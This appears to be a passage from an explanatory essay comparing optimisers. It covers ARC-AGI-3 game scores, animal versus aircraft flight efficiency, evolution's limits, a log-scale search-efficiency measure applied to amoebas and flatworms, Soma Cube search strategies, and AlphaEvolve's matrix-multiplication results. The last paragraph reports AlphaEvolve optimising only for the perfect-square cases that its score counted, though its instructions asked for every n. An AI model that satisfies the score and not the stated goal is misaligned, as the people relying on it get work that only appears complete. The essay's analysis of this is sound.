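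Systems designed specifically for these games show how misleading public scores can be. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with a self-reported 100% on the public games in July. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes another, which uses a freely available model on a single processor. It cleared 143 of the 183 public levels but scored only 16.53 on the hidden games of ARC Prize's competition, which was still far above an earlier prize-winner's 1.21. The hidden games are harder, the contest has a nine-hour limit and the two figures use different formulas, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop.

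Part of Banwait's system did transfer well. The descriptions of each screen that it gives the model always reproduced the grid correctly on 23 games that weren't used to design it. Its guesses about what the objects were for were right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the kind of guess. Unlike geometry, the purpose of a red square changes from game to game. Banwait therefore has the system present such guesses as uncertain and suggest one action to test each.

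He also argues that models fail at these games mainly because they receive the grid as a list of numbers. He tested this in a single trial on one opening level, where Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without solving it. With a picture it needed 12 to 24, and with a picture, a description and the ability to run code it needed 6. Memory also mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol almost tripled its score in OpenAI's experiment while still receiving only text.

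Other evidence of transfer is more anecdotal. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. But that data presumably included a lot about the first *Slay the Spire*, so the sequel was less unfamiliar than its release date suggests.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows success on only a limited range of problems. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the game signals when the player has won. Chollet and his colleagues had argued in the benchmark paper that current models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. The games provide that check, so Astra's success doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar problem that lacks one, such as deciding which of two research projects is worth five years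 of work. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

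## Different optimisers on the same problem

Optimisers as different as evolution and a language model are easiest to compare when they have worked on the same task, because the same ordering then applies to both. But the ordering doesn't supply a baseline, and some of the most striking comparisons depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

### Flying on little energy

In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, compared two animals with nine machines. It used two measures. One is the distance flown per unit of energy, which favours very light fliers. The other multiplies that distance by the flier's mass, to account for the energy needed to move a heavier body. The table shows some of the results, along with a tenth machine that AI Impacts added in 2022.

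| Flier | Distance per kilojoule | Mass × distance per joule (kg·m) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100–600 km | 0.07–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 m | 1.4–3.0 |
| Model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic | 32 m | 0.09–0.16 |
| Human-powered Gossamer Albatross | 2–4.6 m | 0.19–0.46 |
| Wright Flyer | 8–18 cm | 0.02–0.06 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 2 mm | 0.39–0.83 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 1,490 m | 112 |

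In 2020 the animals led on both measures. The butterfly flew at least 3,000 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, the model aircraft. When mass counted too, the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the Boeing 747.

The updated AI Impacts page concludes that engineers now win on mass times distance, because of the Zephyr, an uncrewed solar aircraft. It puts the margin at about two orders of magnitude, but the figures in the table give a factor of roughly 40 to 80. The butterfly still wins on distance alone, by a factor of about 200.

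The Zephyr's score is doubtful, however, because Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* describes the aircraft as powered only by sunlight, which AI Impacts didn't count. The background figures on AI Impacts' wiki include a flight of over 30,000 nautical miles (about 55,600 km) and batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram. At 1,490 metres per kilojoule, that flight would take about 37,000 kilojoules, which is the charge in 24 kilograms of such batteries. AI Impacts therefore seems to have divided the distance of a flight lasting more than 50 days by the energy in a single battery charge. If the aircraft used a full charge every night, its score on the second measure would fall to about 2, which is within the albatross's range, even without counting the sunlight it used by day.

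The animals also use energy from the wind. Albatrosses get much of theirs this way, which is probably why their fastest measured ground speed, 24 metres per second, was twice the average. According to the blog post *flights of wonder*, a monarch can probably fly 100 km on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, but this figure also leaves out the wind, which seems central to how monarchs fly. Using wind or sunlight well takes good design and deserves some credit, but a flier that gets nearly all its energy from them can get almost any score on these measures.

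AI Impacts regards the comparison as weak evidence, since it chose the examples informally and none of the fliers was designed only for efficiency. Boeing's engineers wanted to move hundreds of passengers quickly, and an albatross also has to catch squid and raise chicks. The measures also apply to the fliers rather than to the processes that designed them. There is no baseline for calculating bits, and the measures don't account for how long each process took. Birds have been flying for some 150 million years, while engineers improved aircraft about fifteenfold on the second measure between the Wright Flyer of 1903 and the 747-400 of the 1980s.

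### Wheels and self-copying machines

Some designs are easy for engineers and nearly impossible for natural selection, and others are the reverse. Freely rotating wheels are known to have evolved three times. Yudkowsky names two of these cases in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), the bacterial flagellum and ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel. Both are molecular machines. A reader suggested the mantis shrimp, but it rolls its whole body along the ground, and nobody in the discussion could think of an animal with a wheel on an axle. Engineers, however, can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

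The optimisers differ in which intermediate steps they can use. Suppose trait B raises fitness by 5%, but only in animals that also have trait A. If 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is only 0.05%. A new mutation's chance of spreading is about twice its advantage, so B has a 0.1% chance. Once every animal has A, B's chance is 10%. Selection therefore tends to add one part at a time.

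A large wheel is hard to evolve this way. To turn freely, it would have to be separate from the blood vessels and nerves that keep a limb alive, so an animal with a half-separated wheel would probably have a damaged leg. Engineers don't have this problem. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon.

The advantage shifts to evolution when the machine must also copy itself. Every ancestor of the butterfly could reproduce, so selection only had to modify working replicators. An engineer who starts with a small flying machine would have to add a way to make every part, including the parts that make other parts, and would have nothing that copied itself until the set was complete. One reader proposed that a machine shop, a smelter and some blueprints could together make all their own components, but people would have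 to run the shop, and it would be far larger than a butterfly.

### Scoring a search against blind search

A butterfly and a machine shop have no common score. The philosopher Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin propose one that they think could apply to any living system. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀ (average cost of blind search / average cost of the system's own search)

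Blind search here means a random walk through the same possible states, with the same moves available and the same resources used for each move. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each further point means a tenfold reduction in the resources used. One point equals log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits.

K differs from strength because it also depends on how many tests the search needed. In the earlier example, an engineer and a computer reach equally strong results, but the engineer needs 20 tests where random testing needs about a million, so the engineer's K is log₁₀ (1,000,000 / 20) = 4.7. The computer draws designs at random, so its K is 0 however fast it runs. K therefore measures the quality of the search method and excludes the speed of the hardware.

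Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium*, a single-celled amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. From measurements of how quickly these cells wander when there is no trail, they calculate that blind search would take

distance² / rate of wandering = 100² / (30 to 40) = 250 to 333 minutes

or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the time with a trail at about 100 seconds. The cell is then 150 to 200 times as efficient as blind search, and K is 2.2 to 2.3.

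The 100 seconds looks too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that the cell extends a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If it advances by the full length of each bulge, it needs 500 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, which reduces the saving to a factor of 30 or 40 and K to about 1.5. They acknowledge that another common version of the formula halves the time for blind search, which would lower K by a further 0.3. The formula also has an error that makes K too low. It estimates how long a cell takes to drift 100 micrometres in any direction, but the food lies in only one, so a blind cell would usually take much longer to find it. The cell probably does much better than chance, but the estimated saving could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

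### A flatworm and a poison

In the second example, experimenters kept *Dugesia japonica* flatworms in a barium solution, and about 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. By day 37, the worms had grown complete new heads that tolerated barium. The change wasn't genetic, because worms that spent the next 30 days in fresh water lost their heads again when they were put back in barium. In the tolerant heads, the activity of about 2,700 of 138,026 gene sequences had risen or fallen.

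Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a change in ten particular genes out of those 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. They imagine that each of the worm's 100,000 stem cells tries one combination every 30 hours, the time a stem cell takes to divide. Then

5.6 × 10^27 / 100,000 × 30 hours = about 6 × 10^27 seconds

The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so K = log₁₀ (6 × 10^27 / 3.2 × 10^6) = 21.3. (At one point Chis-Ciure and Levin describe this as a "ten-billion-fold" saving, but their own calculation gives about 10^21.)

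Nobody measured the number ten. The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| What tolerance is assumed to require | K |
|---|---|
| The right 2 genes out of 2,700 | 0.1 |
| The right 5 out of 2,700 | 8.6 |
| The right 10 out of 2,700 (published version) | 21.3 |
| The right 20 out of 2,700 | 43.7 |
| The right 10 out of all 138,026 | 38.4 |
| 10 out of 2,700, where one combination in a billion works | 2.5 |

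With two genes, blind search would take about 46 days, so the worm would have almost no advantage over chance. In the last row there are still ten genes, but more than one combination can work. Many different changes might protect a cell from barium, and even if only one combination in a billion did, the worm's score would be close to the amoeba's.

The calculation also assumes that getting nine genes right is no better than getting none right. If each correct change made a cell slightly more tolerant, testing the genes one at a time would take at most 2,700 tests to find each of the ten, or 27,000 in all. The stem cells could run that many tests in a single round if they could share the results. This very simple method would beat blind search by an astronomical factor, so a high K shows that a search wasn't blind but is little evidence that it was clever.

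Chis-Ciure and Levin recognise some of this. They write that K is only as good as its model of blind search, and see an advantage in the fact that anyone using their method has to state their assumptions. But they also call 21 a minimum, because they left out many genes and processes that could have enlarged the search. It would be a minimum only if at least ten genes had to change and very few combinations worked. As it stands, the gap between 2 and 21 isn't evidence that flatworms search better than amoebas.

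### What each strategy saves in a block puzzle

Blind search is much easier to model when researchers can run it. The Soma Cube is a puzzle with seven pieces, each made of three or four small cubes, that fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube in 240 different ways. In *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025) wrote programs that imitate strategies people use with such puzzles, and measured how much of the search each strategy avoids.

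Their measure starts from the branching factor, the number of moves available at a given point. In the Soma Cube it averages about 29 and falls as the cube fills up. A good strategy doesn't consider all those moves, so Kardeş and colleagues count the positions a program generates, N, and find the *effective* branching factor b that satisfies

1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴ + b⁵ + b⁶ = N

Here b is the number of options per step that would produce N positions if every step offered equally many. Small reductions in b save a lot of work. As an illustration, the program generates 1,111,111 positions if b is 10 and 19,531, or 57 times fewer, if b is 5. That saving would be 1.8 points on Chis-Ciure and Levin's scale.

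The simplest program puts pieces in random free spaces and takes the last one back when it gets stuck. Kardeş and colleagues then added other strategies:

- **Filling in order.** The program starts in a corner and works outwards, or completes the bottom layer first, as gravity encourages people to do on a table.
- **Pruning.** It abandons a position as soon as there is an isolated gap of one or two cells, since every piece has at least three cubes.
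- **Hardest place first.** It looks for the empty cell that the fewest pieces can fill, and deals with that one next. A person does something similar by starting with the corners.
- **Landmarks.** It stores partly built cubes that lead to many solutions, along with others that lead to none, and uses them in later searches. Experts likewise remember familiar groups of pieces as single units.

Landmarks saved the most, followed by pruning. Filling in order also changed when mistakes were found. The random program usually backtracked early, while the program that worked from a corner backtracked mainly at the last piece.

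A program needs a long search to find landmarks before it can use them. The more landmarks it stored, the longer this preparation took and the faster it solved the puzzle afterwards. If N counts only the later search, the effective branching factor gives the program credit for knowledge it already had. Chollet objected to intelligence tests for the same reason.

No people took part in the experiment. Kardeş and colleagues used earlier psychological research to match the programs to human strategies, so the results show how much each strategy could save, not how much people actually save by using it. The results also help explain why the physical puzzle is so much easier than the same problem in symbols. Written as a logical formula, the Soma Cube has over 150,000 clauses, and no one could solve it by reasoning through them. With real pieces, a solver never has to work out that two of them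 can't occupy the same space, and can see at a glance when a gap can't be filled.

### Multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication lets us compare people and machines directly, because both have searched for faster methods and anyone can check a proposed method exactly. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly to large matrices by splitting them into smaller blocks. Each doubling of the matrix size then multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8, and the total work for n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³.

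Two levels of Strassen's method multiply 4 × 4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 steps. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a method that takes 48. AlphaEvolve starts with a computer program and asks a language model to suggest changes. It runs each altered program, scores the result, and keeps the best versions to change further. In this case the programs themselves searched for ways to multiply matrices. One change replaced gradient descent with a method that converged faster.

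AlphaEvolve selects among variations as evolution does, but a model trained on a great deal of code produces them. The model can change many connected parts of a program at once, which a random mutation almost never does successfully. In 2007 Yudkowsky thought that programs imitating evolution were good at adjusting a shape to meet many criteria, or at writing very short algorithms, but hopeless at designing anything larger. His criticism applied to random changes, so AlphaEvolve doesn't refute it.

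*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices of 54 different sizes, and that it matched the best known method for 38 sizes and improved on it for 14. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix from 66 to 63.

Other researchers soon improved on AlphaEvolve's results. By June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) had a 48-multiplication method that didn't need complex numbers. It also algebraically converted AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication method from complex numbers to ordinary fractions. In August, *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2025) presented a method for 3 × 3 matrices that uses 23 multiplications, as an older method by Julian Laderman does, and only 60 additions.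 The two methods tie on multiplications, but a ranking that also counts additions can separate them.

*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, repeats the exaggerated claim that the 48-step method was the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years. The claim is true only for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary or complex numbers, and only among methods that can be applied recursively. Applying the 48-step method recursively gives an exponent of log₄ 48 = 2.792, slightly better than Strassen's 2.81. Mathematicians had already reduced the exponent to about 2.371 by other means, though those methods save work only on matrices too large to be practical.

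*ResearchEVO* also objects that AlphaEvolve's method is a set of numbers that nobody can explain. Anyone can verify the result by multiplying it out, so the lack of an explanation matters more for later work. An explanation might suggest what to try for 5 × 5 matrices.

### How much of the gain was AlphaEvolve's?

A result from August 2026 lets us separate AlphaEvolve's contribution from that of the people who used it. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Its method turns the search for a better bound into a very large numerical problem, and any valid solution to that problem proves an upper bound.

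The researchers first reformulated the problem and designed a new gradient-based method that could handle about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. This lowered the limit by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved their method, which lowered the limit by a further 0.000065, or 40% of the total reduction.

This comparison has a better baseline than most, since Dupont and colleagues measured what their own method achieved before AlphaEvolve changed it. But it doesn't show what AlphaEvolve would have done without them, or whether they could have found the last 40% themselves with more time. The shares can't be converted into bits, because nobody knows the probability that a random change to the method would do as well. The practical gain is tiny. For matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent would reduce the work by about 0.2%, if nothing else changed.

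AlphaEvolve's selection also works only on what the score measures. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem that depends on a whole number n. The instructions asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every n, but the score counted only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all the squares. Some of its programs produced that solution directly, while others found something that worked without identifying the principle behind it. For other values of n, the program whose results the researchers plotted gave the best possible construction only some of the time. A program that solved the general problem would have scored no higher than one that solved it only for squares, so selection would not have favoured it. The researchers suggest scoring every n as a natural next experiment.
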